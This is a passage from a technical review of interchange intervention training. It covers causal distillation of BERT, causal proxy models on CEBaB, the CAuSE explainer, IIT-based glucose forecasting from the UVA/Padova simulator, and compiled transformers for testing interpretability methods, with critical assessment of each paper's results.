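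When the target is a network, nobody has to know an algorithm for the task. This helps with tasks such as guessing a missing word, for which no short algorithm exists. The labels also contain more information, because the target gives a probability for every possible answer. But the trained network may be no easier to understand than its target. In the digit task, each quadrant had a meaning people could state, such as "the digit in the top-left image". A layer trained to act like layers 5 and 6 of BERT has only the meaning those layers have, which usually nobody knows.

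### Causal distillation

Distillation trains a small network, the student, to reproduce the outputs of a larger one, the teacher. DistilBERT, a six-layer version of BERT, was trained with three losses. One scores its guesses for words hidden in the text, one compares its probabilities for those words with BERT's, and one compares the two models' final states. In *Causal Distillation for Language Models*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2022) objected that matching states may train the student to copy every feature of the teacher's states, whatever that feature's role in producing the answer. They added a fourth loss, which compares the two models under interchange interventions.

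In their illustration, the base is "I ate some ___." and the source is "The water ___ solid." The teacher has six layers and the student three, and layer 2 of the student is aligned with layers 3 and 4 of the teacher. Each model processes the source, and its hidden states at "water" in the aligned layers are recorded. Each model then processes the base with its recorded states replacing those at "ate". The teacher's most probable word for the blank is now "pizza" and the student's is "salad", so training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

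There is no rule for how a sentence about eating should continue when part of "water" replaces part of "ate". "Pizza" is the right label only because the teacher produces it. In the notation used for IIT, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{causal}}(\theta)=\sum_{b,\,s}\mathrm{CE}_S\Big(\mathrm{IntInv}\big(\mathcal{T},b,s,\Pi(N)\big),\ \mathrm{IntInv}\big(\mathcal{S}^{\theta},b,s,N\big)\Big)$$

Here 𝒯 is the teacher, 𝒮 is the student with weights θ, N is a set of student neurons, and Π(N) is the set of teacher neurons aligned with it. CE_S is a smoothed cross-entropy, which flattens both sets of probabilities so that unlikely words count for more. The teacher's weights stay frozen. Wu and colleagues add this loss to the three standard ones with equal weight.

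This reverses the usual roles, because the simple model (the student) changes to fit the larger network (the teacher). If the two gave the same output under every matching intervention, the student would be a causal abstraction of the teacher.

Wu and colleagues used BERT, with its 12 layers, as the teacher and trained students with six or three layers of the same width. They tried three alignments:

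- **Full.** Every student layer corresponds to a block of consecutive teacher layers, two for the six-layer student and four for the three-layer one.
- **Middle.** Only the middle layers of the two models correspond.
- **Late.** The first two student layers correspond to two layers near the end of the teacher.

At each step, the program picks one aligned student layer at random and copies its states at 30% of the token positions. The training text was WikiText, which has about 100 million tokens from Wikipedia; the original DistilBERT was trained on 3.3 billion. Training took about nine hours on four A100 GPUs. For comparison, Wu and colleagues trained students on the same text using only the three standard losses.

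### What the six-layer student gained

The table gives averages for the six-layer student, with the spread between runs in brackets. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the hidden words. A value of 15 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely words. The GLUE score is an average over eight language-understanding tasks. SQuAD is a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, and exact match is the percentage of answers identical to a reference answer.

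| Training | Perplexity (lower is better) | GLUE | SQuAD, exact match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard distillation | 15.69 (1.51) | 75.80 (0.42) | 70.23 (0.75) |
| Causal, middle alignment | 14.32 (0.12) | 76.71 (0.47) | 71.93 (0.31) |
| Causal, late alignment | 14.93 (0.23) | 76.80 (0.34) | 71.47 (0.28) |
| Causal, full alignment | 13.59 (0.25) | 76.67 (0.21) | 71.96 (0.29) |
| Causal, full alignment, final states also compared after swaps | 13.45 (0.19) | 77.14 (0.37) | 71.94 (0.31) |

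The best causal students beat the standard student by 1.34 points on GLUE and 1.73 on SQuAD, which Wu and colleagues report as relative gains of 1.77% and 2.46%. Every GLUE task improved, but over 40% of the average gain comes from judging whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable, where the score rose from 40.43 to 45.17. For the three-layer student, full alignment lowered perplexity from 29.51 to 24.85 and raised GLUE from 67.42 to 69.36. More than half of that GLUE gain comes from the task of rating how similar two sentences are.

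Wu and colleagues point out that their student keeps 97% of the original DistilBERT's GLUE score when trained on 97% less text. Only about two percentage points of this come from the causal loss, since the standard student trained on the same text keeps 95%.

It is less clear why the causal loss helps. Every swap gives the student another set of teacher probabilities to learn from, so the causal student receives more supervision per sentence than the standard one, but its training takes more computation. As with the digit images, part of the gain may come from this extra supervision. Training the standard student on the teacher's probabilities for additional ordinary text could separate this effect from any benefit of the swaps themselves, but the paper does not include that comparison.

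Wu and colleagues' results are good evidence that the extra loss helps training, but weak evidence that the student acquired the teacher's causal structure. The full, middle and late alignments have GLUE scores within 0.13 points of each other, even though the late alignment pairs the student's first layers with the end of the teacher, where the states are almost finished. If the student did better because it copied the order of the teacher's steps, we would expect such different pairings to matter more. They do matter for perplexity, where full alignment is clearly best. Wu and colleagues also did not try a deliberately wrong alignment, and they do not report how often student and teacher agree after new swaps.

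### Transferring a known mechanism

A student trained in the standard way can lose its teacher's mechanisms. *What Survives Distillation?* (2026) looks for circuits in GPT-2 and its student DistilGPT-2, which has half as many layers. A circuit is the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given computation. One circuit in GPT-2 finds the right name to end a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". It has several stages, some in late layers that the student lacks, and it did not survive distillation. Another circuit, which chooses a number greater than a given one, survived in compressed form, with its late steps moved into the student's upper layers.

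Researchers who already know which circuit they want to keep can target it directly. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) transfers a known circuit for entity tracking, or following the state of things mentioned in a text, from a Llama model with 8 billion weights to one with 1 billion. It compares each part of the student's circuit with its counterpart in the teacher, both in its activations and in how much it affects the answer. Unlike causal distillation, which aligns whole layers whatever they contain, this approach starts from a mechanism people have already interpreted.

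Like Wu and colleagues' work, *OPMD* (2026) focuses on how states affect later computation. It uses a learned projection to insert the teacher's states into a frozen copy of the student, and takes the training targets from the copy's subsequent computation. The student therefore learns from how the teacher's information affects its own later layers, and does not have to match the teacher's states directly.

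### A proxy that stores each concept in its own slice

Suppose a classifier predicts the star rating of a restaurant review that praises the food but complains about the noise, and we want to know how much the complaint affected the prediction. We could rewrite the complaint and run the classifier again, but in everyday use only the original review is available. *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-Based Model Explanations* (Wu, D'Oosterlinck et al., 2022) trains a second network to predict what the classifier would output for the rewritten review.

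This second network, the proxy, starts as a copy of the classifier. For a classifier based on BERT, Wu and colleagues took the state at the first position of layer 10, which summarises the text, and divided its 768 numbers into four slices of 192, one each for food, service, noise and ambiance. Training then makes each slice carry the information about its concept.

The reviews come from *CEBaB* (Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark for methods that explain text classifiers. It starts from 2,299 OpenTable restaurant reviews. People rewrote each one to change a single concept, for example to turn a negative remark about the food into a positive one, bringing the total to 15,089 texts. Five crowdworkers gave each text a star rating, and five labelled each concept as positive, negative or unknown.

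One training step uses three reviews. The base review complains about the noise. The edited review is the same text with a positive remark about noise instead. The source is any other review that is positive about noise.

1. Run the frozen classifier on the edited review. Its output is the label.
2. Run the proxy on the source and record its noise slice.
3. Run the proxy on the base with the recorded slice in place of its own.
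4. Compare the proxy's output with the label and update the proxy.

Write b̃ for the edited review and H_C for the slice that belongs to concept C. With 𝒩 as the classifier and 𝒫 as the proxy, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{swap}}(\theta)=\mathrm{CE}_S\Big(\mathcal{N}(\tilde b),\ \mathrm{IntInv}\big(\mathcal{P}^{\theta},b,s,H_C\big)\Big)$$

The proxy never receives the edited review, so it can get information about the new noise level only from the copied slice. The source usually differs from the base in other ways, and the label does not reflect those differences. This trains the slice to hold what matters about noise and leave out what matters about food or service.

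Two more losses complete the objective. One trains the proxy to agree with the classifier on unaltered reviews. The other is the multi-task loss from the digit task, with concept labels in place of digits. The swap loss has three times the weight of each of the other two.

In causal distillation, the labels come from swaps inside the teacher. Here they come from the classifier's answers to edited text, so the method doesn't use the classifier's internal states, although it does copy the weights at the start. Using edited text also gives the intermediate variables names that people understand. But the slices show only how the proxy is organized. The classifier may compute the same answers differently, and it need not have a separate place for noise.

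Few datasets have human-edited reviews, so Wu and colleagues also tried a method that doesn't need them. For each base review, they looked for another real review with the same concept labels except for the one they wanted to change. This produced 74,574 training pairs, compared with 19,684 from human edits. The sampled reviews describe different meals in different words, so they approximate a true edit much less closely than human-edited ones do.

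### Predicting the effect of an edit

CEBaB measures how well a method predicts the change in the classifier's output when a person edits the review. The true effect is 𝒩(b̃) − 𝒩(b), a list of five differences, one per star rating. The proxy's estimate is its output after the swap minus 𝒩(b). The error is the average distance between the two over the set D of test pairs:

$$\mathrm{Error}=\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(b,\,\tilde b)\,\in D}\mathrm{Dist}\Big(\mathcal{N}(\tilde b)-\mathcal{N}(b),\ \ \mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{P},b,s,H_C)-\mathcal{N}(b)\Big)$$

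The benchmark uses three distances to compare the actual and predicted changes. Cosine distance compares only their directions, NormDiff compares only their sizes, and L2 (straight-line) distance reflects both. If an edit moves 0.4 of the probability from two stars to four and a method predicts a move of 0.2, the cosine distance is 0, and the other two are both about 0.28.

In the L2 distance, 𝒩(b) cancels out, leaving the gap between the proxy's output after the swap and the classifier's output on the edited review. The swap loss trains the proxy to close this same gap. The earlier methods in the comparison were not trained on counterfactual pairs, so part of the proxies' advantage comes from training on what the benchmark measures. When Wu and colleagues gave the same pairs to S-Learner, one of the best earlier methods, its errors barely changed, so more data alone does not explain their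 advantage.

They also tested GPT-3, which rewrote the review after being given a few example pairs. The classifier then processed the new text. The table shows L2 errors (lower is better) from *Causal Proxy Models for Concept-based Model Explanations*. "Best earlier" is the lowest error any previously tested method had reached on CEBaB for that classifier. The "token" column is for a second kind of proxy that does not use IIT.

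| Classifier | Best earlier | Sampled reviews: GPT-3 | Token | Slices | Human edits: GPT-3 | Token | Slices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| RoBERTa | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| GPT-2 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.51 | 0.43 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| LSTM | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.52 | 0.54 |

Both proxies beat the earlier methods by a wide margin when they learn from human edits. The gains are smaller with sampled reviews, and in one case there is no gain, since the slice proxy's NormDiff of 0.45 for RoBERTa only equals the best earlier result. Wu and colleagues' claim that their proxies win "in every evaluation setting by a large margin" is therefore slightly too strong.

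GPT-3 comes close to the proxies when its examples are human edits, and for the LSTM it beats both proxies on all three distances. This comparison dates from 2022, and a current language model would probably write better edits, so accuracy is probably a weaker reason to use proxies now. Proxies still avoid a call to a large model for every explanation.

The proxies rate reviews about as well as the classifiers they copy. Wu and colleagues measured this with macro-F1, which gives each of the five ratings equal weight. After training on human edits, the slice proxy scored 0.69 for BERT (the original classifier scored 0.70), 0.71 for RoBERTa (0.70), 0.68 for GPT-2 (0.65) and 0.59 for the LSTM (0.60). When it was trained on sampled reviews instead, its score fell to 0.67 for BERT and 0.56 for the LSTM.

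### What the slices add

The token proxy is simpler. It learns a new token for each possible change, such as "noise becomes positive", and receives the original review with that token at the end. Like the slice proxy, it is trained to match the classifier's output on the edited review. It predicted the effects of edits about as well as the slice proxy, slightly worse with sampled reviews and slightly better with human edits. IIT is therefore not necessary for accurate predictions on CEBaB.

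Within the slice proxy, though, the IIT loss accounts for nearly all of the reduction in error. For BERT with human edits, removing the multi-task loss raised the L2 error only from 0.45 to 0.47, while removing the IIT loss raised it to 0.79. A copy of the classifier with no further training had an error of 0.80. As in the digit task, multi-task training alone did not make the rest of the network use the slices.

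The slices' contents also matter. The error for GPT-2 rose from 0.41 to 0.58 when Wu and colleagues copied slices from random reviews instead of reviews with the right concept label.

The slice proxy has a clearer advantage when it explains its own ratings. Wu and colleagues used the proxy as the classifier and compared the effect of a swap on its rating with the effect of actually editing the text. The L2 error was lower for slices than for tokens in all eight comparisons, for example 0.38 against 0.42 for BERT with human edits, and 0.41 against 0.66 for the LSTM with sampled reviews. This is a more direct test of the slices, because the effect being predicted now occurs in the same network. Wu and colleagues suggest deploying the proxy in place of the original classifier, in which case the explanation would concern the model that makes the decisions.

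Slices can also be used to trace a concept back to individual words. Wu and colleagues estimated each word's contribution to a positive rating through one slice at a time. In their example, a review complains of loud music and tasteless decorations but praises friendly waiters and delicious pasta. In a proxy trained with IIT but without the multi-task loss, "loud" counted most heavily against the restaurant in the noise slice, and "friendly" and "waiter" counted in its favour in the service slice. The totals matched the review, negative for noise and ambiance and positive for food and service, whereas multi-task training alone gave positive totals for all four.

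This example is only one sentence, and the full proxy, trained with both losses, does worse on it. Its total for food is −0.88, even though the sentence calls the pasta delicious. Even the better version assigned some credit to "delicious" in the service slice.

Another test also showed that the concepts are not fully separate. To remove the influence of food, Wu and colleagues copied in food slices from reviews that don't mention food. The correlation between the food label and the predicted rating fell by 57.5%, but the correlations for the other concepts changed too.

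### Explanations in sentences

*CAuSE* (Bandyopadhyay, Bhattacharjee and colleagues, 2025) uses an IIT loss to train a network that explains a classifier's decisions in words. The classifiers, which stay frozen, process an image and a text together, for example to detect offensive memes. Each has an encoder that turns the input into a list of numbers c, and a small network C₁ that predicts a class from c.

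The explainer also starts from c:

1. A small network converts c into a form that GPT-2 can use as its first token.
2. GPT-2 writes an explanation.
3. An aggregator adds up the scores that GPT-2 gave to every token in its vocabulary, over the whole text, and converts the totals into a list as long as c.
4. A second network C₂, with the same architecture as C₁, predicts the class from that list.

Four losses train the explainer. The first trains GPT-2 to write like the explanations in the training data, which people wrote for two of the datasets and GPT-4o wrote for the third. The second trains C₂ to predict the same class probabilities as C₁. The third is the IIT loss, and the fourth moves the weights of C₂ towards those of C₁. After training, producing an explanation requires only the first two steps.

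For the IIT loss, the program copies the values of a random 20% of C₁'s neurons from its run on one input into its run on another, does the same with the matching neurons in C₂, and compares the two outputs. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues reverse the usual names, taking the values from the input they call the base and inserting them into the run on the source. This is still a standard interchange intervention, and the naming doesn't affect training because both inputs come from the same pool.

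The more serious difference is that the swaps take place in C₁ and C₂, so they never change the words of the explanation. C₁ and C₂ have the same architecture, and the fourth loss pushes them towards the same weights. If their weights are equal and C₂ receives exactly c, every swap matches automatically. The IIT loss can therefore train the explainer to pass c through GPT-2 and recover it, but no swap tests what the words of the explanation mean.

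The aggregator also doesn't receive the finished sentence. It receives scores for GPT-2's whole vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, which leaves ample room to encode c even if the highest-scoring tokens form an unrelated sentence. C₂ could therefore agree with C₁ under every intervention even if the sentence gave the wrong reason.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues offer a proof that the explainer is a causal abstraction of the classifier. It depends on a lemma that the path through GPT-2 returns c unchanged, which they prove only for an idealised case with two neurons and equal weights. They also calculate that 111 training steps are enough to include each of the 557,440 neurons in at least one swap, with a probability of 99.999%. However, the two networks may still disagree on a neuron after it has been swapped, and including each neuron once covers very few of the possible combinations.

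### How well the explanations track the classifier

To test the explainer, Bandyopadhyay and colleagues alter c just enough to make the classifier choose a different class, then check whether the explainer's class changes with it. They score this agreement with F1. Some altered inputs lead GPT-2 to write text that names no class, so the final score is the harmonic mean of the F1 score and the percentage of usable texts.

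The table shows this score without and with the last two losses (IIT and weight matching). The task in Hateful Memes is to decide whether a meme is offensive, in e-SNLI-VE to decide whether an image supports a sentence, and in VQA-X to answer questions about images.

| Classifier | Hateful Memes | e-SNLI-VE | VQA-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP+MFB | 10.5 → 52.7 | 41.3 → 76.2 | 58.8 → 60.4 |
| VisualBERT | 40.7 → 51.5 | 68.9 → 63.8 | 9.9 → 40.2 |
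| FLAVA | 45.2 → 25.1 | 67.6 → 68.5 | 29.0 → 44.9 |
| Qwen-VL | 65.6 → 66.0 | 69.6 → 80.8 | 8.3 → 28.7 |

The score rises in 10 of the 12 cases, and the average rises from 43.0 to 54.9. The largest gain, for CLIP+MFB on memes, is misleading because agreement fell from 67.9 to 55.4 while the share of texts that name a class rose from 5.7% to 50.1%. Agreement improved in the other 11 cases.

Bandyopadhyay and colleagues credit the IIT loss with these gains, but they always add it together with weight matching. They did not train an explainer in which C₂ is simply a frozen copy of C₁, which would show how much the swaps contribute. All runs used the same random seed, so we don't know how much the scores vary between seeds.

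The score covers only the class, and an explanation can name the right class for the wrong reason. In a further test that comes closer to assessing the reasons, a multimodal language model ranked the explanations by how well they fitted VisualBERT's prediction and the words and image regions that had influenced it most, as estimated by LIME, a standard method. On a scale from 0 to 2, the full explainer scored between 1.01 and 1.15 on the three datasets, and the version without the last two losses scored between 0.67 and 0.93. The advantage is modest and depends on both the language model's rankings and LIME's estimates being accurate.

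Two people also rated 150 explanations for Qwen-VL on a scale from 1 to 5. The full explainer averaged 2.49 for how well its explanations justified the prediction, compared with 2.29 for GPT-2 trained only on the example explanations. It scored lower than GPT-2 on fluency, averaging 2.79 compared with 3.09. The raters could judge whether an explanation justified the prediction without knowing how the classifier had reached it.

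One explanation shows why this matters. When asked whether a picture shows a storm, the classifier answers yes, and the explainer adds "because it is black and white". Bandyopadhyay and colleagues take this as a sign that the classifier may rely on a shortcut instead of recognising storm clouds. That would be useful to know, and could be checked by giving the classifier a colour version of the picture, but they do not report doing so.

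## Predicting blood glucose from a physiological model

The target causal models for digits, grid commands and artificial sentences are correct by definition because they describe tasks that people invented, but a model of the human body can be wrong. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks Applied to Glucose Prediction* (Esponera and Cinà, 2025) uses one as the target for IIT. The network forecasts blood glucose after a meal in people with type 1 diabetes, whose bodies no longer make the insulin that normally lowers glucose, so they have to inject it or wear a pump.

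The causal model comes from the UVA/Padova simulator, a set of differential equations that describe how glucose and insulin move through the body. Esponera and Cinà used simglucose, a Python version of the simulator's 2008 release. Xie, who developed simglucose, documents it in *A Type-1 Diabetes simulator implemented in Python for Reinforcement Learning purpose* (2018).

### Thirteen variables, from the meal to the blood

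The model has 13 state variables:

| Part of the model | Variables |
|---|---|
| Food | solid food in the stomach, liquid food in the stomach, food in the gut |
| Glucose | in the plasma (the liquid part of the blood), in slower tissues such as muscle, under the skin |
| Insulin | two stages under the skin, in the plasma, in the liver |
| Insulin's effects | on uptake by the tissues, and two delayed signals that reduce the liver's glucose production |

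The simulator's makers give the equations in *The UVA/PADOVA Type 1 Diabetes Simulator* (Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues, 2014). The chain from a meal to blood glucose runs through four of the variables:

$$\dot Q_1=D\,\delta(t)-k_{\mathrm{gri}}Q_1,\qquad \dot Q_2=k_{\mathrm{gri}}Q_1-k_{\mathrm{empt}}Q_2,\qquad \dot Q_{\mathrm{gut}}=k_{\mathrm{empt}}Q_2-k_{\mathrm{abs}}Q_{\mathrm{gut}}$$

$$R_a=\frac{f\,k_{\mathrm{abs}}\,Q_{\mathrm{gut}}}{BW},\qquad \dot G_p=EGP+R_a-U_{ii}-E-k_1G_p+k_2G_t,\qquad G=\frac{G_p}{V_G}$$

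A dot over a variable means its rate of change. The meal D enters the stomach all at once as solid food, Q₁. The stomach grinds it into liquid, Q₂, and empties it into the gut at a rate that depends on how full the stomach is. The gut absorbs it, and a fraction f reaches the blood. Dividing by body weight BW gives R_a, the rate at which meal glucose appears in the plasma. Plasma glucose G_p also gains what the liver produces (EGP), loses what the brain and red blood cells use (U_ii) and what the kidneys excrete (E), and exchanges glucose with the tissues (the last two terms). Dividing G_p by the volume V_G gives the concentration G, in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL).

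An interchange intervention can replace the value of any variable in this chain. For a 70 kg person, with round values of f = 0.9, k_abs = 0.06 per minute and V_G = 1.8 decilitres per kilogram, 10 grams of carbohydrate in the gut adds about 4.3 mg/dL of glucose per minute. If we copy a gut content of 5 grams from a source run, it adds about 2.1 mg/dL per minute. The stomach contents stay as they were in the base run, and the causal model computes the new glucose level from there. That level is the label for the matching swap in the network.

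### Compressing time and breaking two loops

The equations describe continuous change, so a faithful causal model would need a copy of each variable for every moment. With one-minute steps, a 30-minute forecast would need 390 variables and an alignment for all of them. Esponera and Cinà compressed time so that each quantity appears only once.

Compression makes the model circular. Glucose flows from the plasma to the tissues and back, and insulin flows between the plasma and the liver. When each quantity has a separate copy for each minute, these exchanges aren't circular, because the plasma at one minute affects the tissues at the next. Once each quantity is a single variable, plasma glucose and tissue glucose depend on each other, so neither can be computed first. Esponera and Cinà therefore removed terms from the equations so that each exchange runs in only one direction.

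Any such cut changes the physiology. If tissue glucose no longer affects plasma glucose, for example, insulin can't lower blood glucose by helping muscles absorb it, and only its effect on the liver remains. If plasma glucose no longer affects tissue glucose, the tissues don't receive glucose from the blood. The target is therefore simpler than the simulator, which already simplifies real physiology.

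### The networks and their virtual patients

The networks take 20 inputs. Each variable has its own module, a group of neurons aligned with it. Esponera and Cinà tried three arrangements of the modules: wired like the causal model, so that the gut's module receives the output of the stomach's; placed in parallel; and merged.

The arrangement of the modules affects what the network must do after a swap. When we copy the stomach contents from a source, the causal model recalculates the gut contents and everything that follows. A network wired the same way can do this too. In a parallel arrangement, where no module feeds another, the other modules keep their base values. To produce the right label, the later layers would have to detect that one module is inconsistent with the rest and give it priority, a step the causal model doesn't have.

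Esponera and Cinà compared the arrangements on data from the regular simulator, and none was consistently best. (One figure looks miscopied, since a standard network has the same error at 45 minutes as at 60.) On this evidence, wiring the network like the causal model does not clearly improve accuracy.

For the main experiment they generated 200 virtual patients, 160 for training and 40 for validation, and tested the networks on 30 others. The table gives the square root of the mean squared error in mg/dL:

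| Minutes ahead | Standard training | IIT | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 17.4 | 16.0 | 1.4 |
| 45 | 23.7 | 23.2 | 0.5 |
| 60 | 31.3 | 29.8 | 1.5 |
| 120 | 26.5 | 25.4 | 1.1 |

IIT is better at all four horizons, but only by 2% to 8%. Dalla Man and colleagues set the insulin doses for the 2013 version of their virtual patients so that glucose peaks 40 to 80 mg/dL above its starting level after a meal with 50 grams of carbohydrate, so a gain of about 1 mg/dL is unlikely to change anyone's treatment. Esponera and Cinà report a larger gain at 120 minutes, a drop of 128.34 in mean squared error, but the two errors listed beside it differ by only 61.55.

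Their introduction also suggests that IIT could help networks learn from less data. None of the experiments varies the amount of data, so this remains untested.

### Reading the loss variable by variable

Esponera and Cinà propose using the separate loss for each intermediate variable to diagnose which parts of the mechanism the network has captured. If the loss is high for swaps of the gut contents and low for swaps of liver insulin, the network has captured the insulin part better than the gut part. No other IIT experiment described so far uses the loss this way, and doing so requires no extra computation because training already computes these losses.

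Their results don't yet show that it works. They computed the breakdown for only one random seed, and the differences between variables are far smaller than the spread around each average. The ranking of the variables could easily change in another run.

The raw numbers would be hard to compare even with many seeds, because the variables affect glucose by different amounts. Suppose swapping liver insulin typically changes the right answer by 2 mg/dL, and swapping the gut contents changes it by 40. A network that predicts well but ignores both swaps would have a squared error of about 4 on the first and 1,600 on the second, despite having learned neither mechanism. A variable with no remaining path to blood glucose after the cuts would look perfectly learned, because swapping it wouldn't change the right answer.

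A fairer diagnostic would divide each variable's loss by the loss of a network that gives the base run's correct answer whatever is swapped in:

$$\text{relative loss}(V)=\frac{\sum_{b,s}\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{C},b,s,V)-\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{N},b,s,\Pi(V))\big)^2}{\sum_{b,s}\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\mathcal{C},b,s,V)-\mathcal{C}(b)\big)^2}$$

A value near 0 would mean that the network follows the causal model when V changes, and a value near 1 would mean that it does no better than if it ignored the change. A scale like this is necessary because IIA counts exact matches. That works for digits, which are either right or wrong, but glucose is continuous, so a forecast almost never matches exactly.

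### How close this is to real use

*Inducing Causal Structure Applied to Glucose Prediction for T1DM Patients*, the conference version of the paper, presents the work as a step towards real-world problems and describes simglucose as approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The FDA's acceptance is narrower than this suggests. It applies to the original UVA/Padova simulator and, according to Dalla Man and colleagues, lets it replace preclinical trials of certain insulin treatments, but only for single meals. Xie offers simglucose, the Python version, "for research purpose only", and the version with two flows removed differs even more from what the FDA reviewed.

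The patients are simulated too. For the 2008 release, the makers had reliable data on how the model's parameters vary between people only for adults without diabetes, so they shifted the averages to represent type 1 diabetes and kept the variation the same. The 2008 model also described low blood glucose poorly, and errors are most dangerous in that range. The 2013 release added equations for it.

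The experiment therefore tests IIT under unusually favourable conditions. The simulator supplies the patients, the right answers and the counterfactual labels, so the target causal model is close to the process that generated the data. The gap between model and process would be much larger with real patients. *Hybrid² Neural ODE Causal Modeling and an Application to Glycemic Response* (Zou, Levine and colleagues, 2024) tested the 2013 simulator on 143 exercise sessions from 78 people with type 1 diabetes. The simulator did poorly at predicting their glucose in the half hour after exercise. Exercise is a hard case because the simulator leaves out several processes that exercise triggers, but it also omits other influences such as stress, sleep and hormone cycles. An earlier review, *Diabetes Technology*, warned that an insulin-control algorithm that does well in simulation may not do well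 in patients.

As in the digit and navigation tasks, the standard network never receives the counterfactual labels that the IIT network learns from. The simulator can generate any number of patients and supplies the values of all 13 variables, so two natural baselines are ordinary training on more patients and multi-task training that also predicts those variables. Without these comparisons, we can't rule out that the gain of about 1 mg/dL comes from the extra supervision alone.

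### A wrong model is as easy to impose as a right one

The IIT loss compares the network with the target causal model but doesn't check whether the causal model is accurate. If the causal model is wrong, its counterfactual labels are wrong, and gradient descent still fits the network to them. Esponera and Cinà acknowledge that IIT will align a network with a flawed model. For future work, they propose deliberately adding false knowledge and testing the result on real data.

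One might expect the ordinary task loss to expose the error, since it uses observed outcomes. In diabetes it may not, because people take insulin when they eat. Zou and colleagues reproduce the problem in a small artificial system. An output y follows the rule dy/dt = −y + x₁ − x₂, where x₁ plays the part of carbohydrate, which raises glucose, and x₂ the part of insulin, which lowers it. In the data, x₂ is almost exactly 1.5 times x₁. Now replace x₁ − x₂ with the false term x₂ − 2x₁, in which insulin raises glucose and carbohydrate lowers it:

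| Inputs | True term, x₁ − x₂ | False term, x₂ − 2x₁ |
|---|---|---|
| As observed: x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| More carbohydrate: x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1.5 | 0.5 | −2.5 |
| More insulin: x₁ = 1, x₂ = 2.5 | −1.5 | 0.5 |

The two rules agree wherever x₂ is 1.5 times x₁, so the observed data barely distinguish them, and ordinary training might learn either. IIT trains the network toward whichever rule the researcher wrote down, because a swap combines the carbohydrate of one run with the insulin of another. If the researcher wrote down the false rule, both losses could still fall almost to zero, and a lower IIT loss would make it more certain that the network had learned that insulin raises glucose.

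Some versions of the simulator contain subtle errors. *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*, a 2026 review, notes that in the 2008 and 2013 versions the same meal produces the same glucose curve at breakfast, lunch and dinner. In real people, sensitivity to insulin changes over the day, and the simulator's makers added this in 2017. IIT with the 2008 model would train a network to respond to a swapped meal in the same way at any hour. If the training data came from real patients, the task loss would penalize this, and the conflict between the two losses would be a useful warning. In Esponera and Cinà's experiment, the data also come from the simulator, so they can't reveal this kind of error.

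A high score after IIT isn't evidence that the physiological model is correct, because the training removes mismatches that might have shown it was wrong.

### Imposing less

Other researchers have tried to build in only the knowledge they are sure of. Zou and colleagues' method needs to know only which of three treatments would leave average glucose highest, for example 0, 50 or 100 grams of carbohydrate after exercise. It penalises a network for choosing the wrong one:

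$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pred}}+\alpha\,\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{causal}}$$

With ordinary training (α = 0), most of the networks chose no better than chance. One predicted that eating nothing would raise glucose most. As α increased, the error rate fell for every type of network, and those built partly from the simulator's equations stayed accurate over a wide range of α. The method also tolerated a moderate share of wrong rankings. A wrong equation is more harmful, though, because it distorts every label that depends on it, whereas wrong rankings in some examples are still outnumbered by correct ones.

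*Interventional Flow Matching* (2026) requires similar knowledge, but not a full simulator. It penalises a glucose forecaster unless insulin lowers its predictions and carbohydrate raises them, both within plausible limits. These methods constrain how the output responds to the inputs, not the steps in between. They therefore rely on fewer assumptions that could be wrong than IIT does, but they don't produce modules that represent the gut or the liver.

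There seems to be no later clinical experiment with IIT. *On the Mechanistic Interpretability of Neural Networks for Causality in Bio-statistics* (Conan, 2025) discusses training networks to be explainable, but its experiments use only networks trained in other ways. The closest work in the physical sciences concerns physics-informed networks, whose training loss penalises violations of known equations. *A Graph-Based Inspection and Intervention Tool for Assessing Mechanistic Learning in PINNs* (2026) points out that such a network can satisfy the equations almost perfectly while its hidden layers bear little relation to the system's causal structure. Its tool searches for layers that correspond to quantities such as mass or damping, then intervenes on them to test the match, including on data unlike the training data.

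## Building networks whose circuits are known

IIT trains a network to follow whatever algorithm a researcher writes down. That is a risk when the algorithm is supposed to describe the human body, but it also lets researchers build networks whose inner workings are known in advance. They need such networks to test interpretability methods, which try to work out how a trained network computes its answers. Many of these methods look for the circuit that carries out a given task. Grading a method means comparing the circuit it finds with the true one, but nobody knows the true circuit of a network trained in the ordinary way.

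Researchers have often had to test their methods against circuits that people found by hand. The best known is the GPT-2 small circuit that finds the right name to end the sentence about Mary and John. Gupta and colleagues checked it on 10,000 sentences by replacing one component's activations at a time with those from another sentence. On average, the output changed in 2.8% of cases for components in the circuit and 0.9% for components outside it, and some components outside the circuit mattered more than some inside. One component in the first layer changed the output in 99.9% of cases. The published circuit leaves it out because the researchers who mapped the circuit did not study it, so a method that correctly identified this component would get a lower score.

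### Compiling a program into a transformer

Researchers can also build a network directly from an algorithm. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) describe Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights.

A transformer keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. Attention heads move information from one token's list to another's, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each token's list separately. Both add their results to the residual stream, where later components can read them. Tracr compiles programs written in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to these two kinds of component.

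One of its example programs computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". It first marks every token as 1 if it is "x" and 0 otherwise, then averages these marks over the current and earlier positions:

| Token | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it "x"? | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Fraction so far | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

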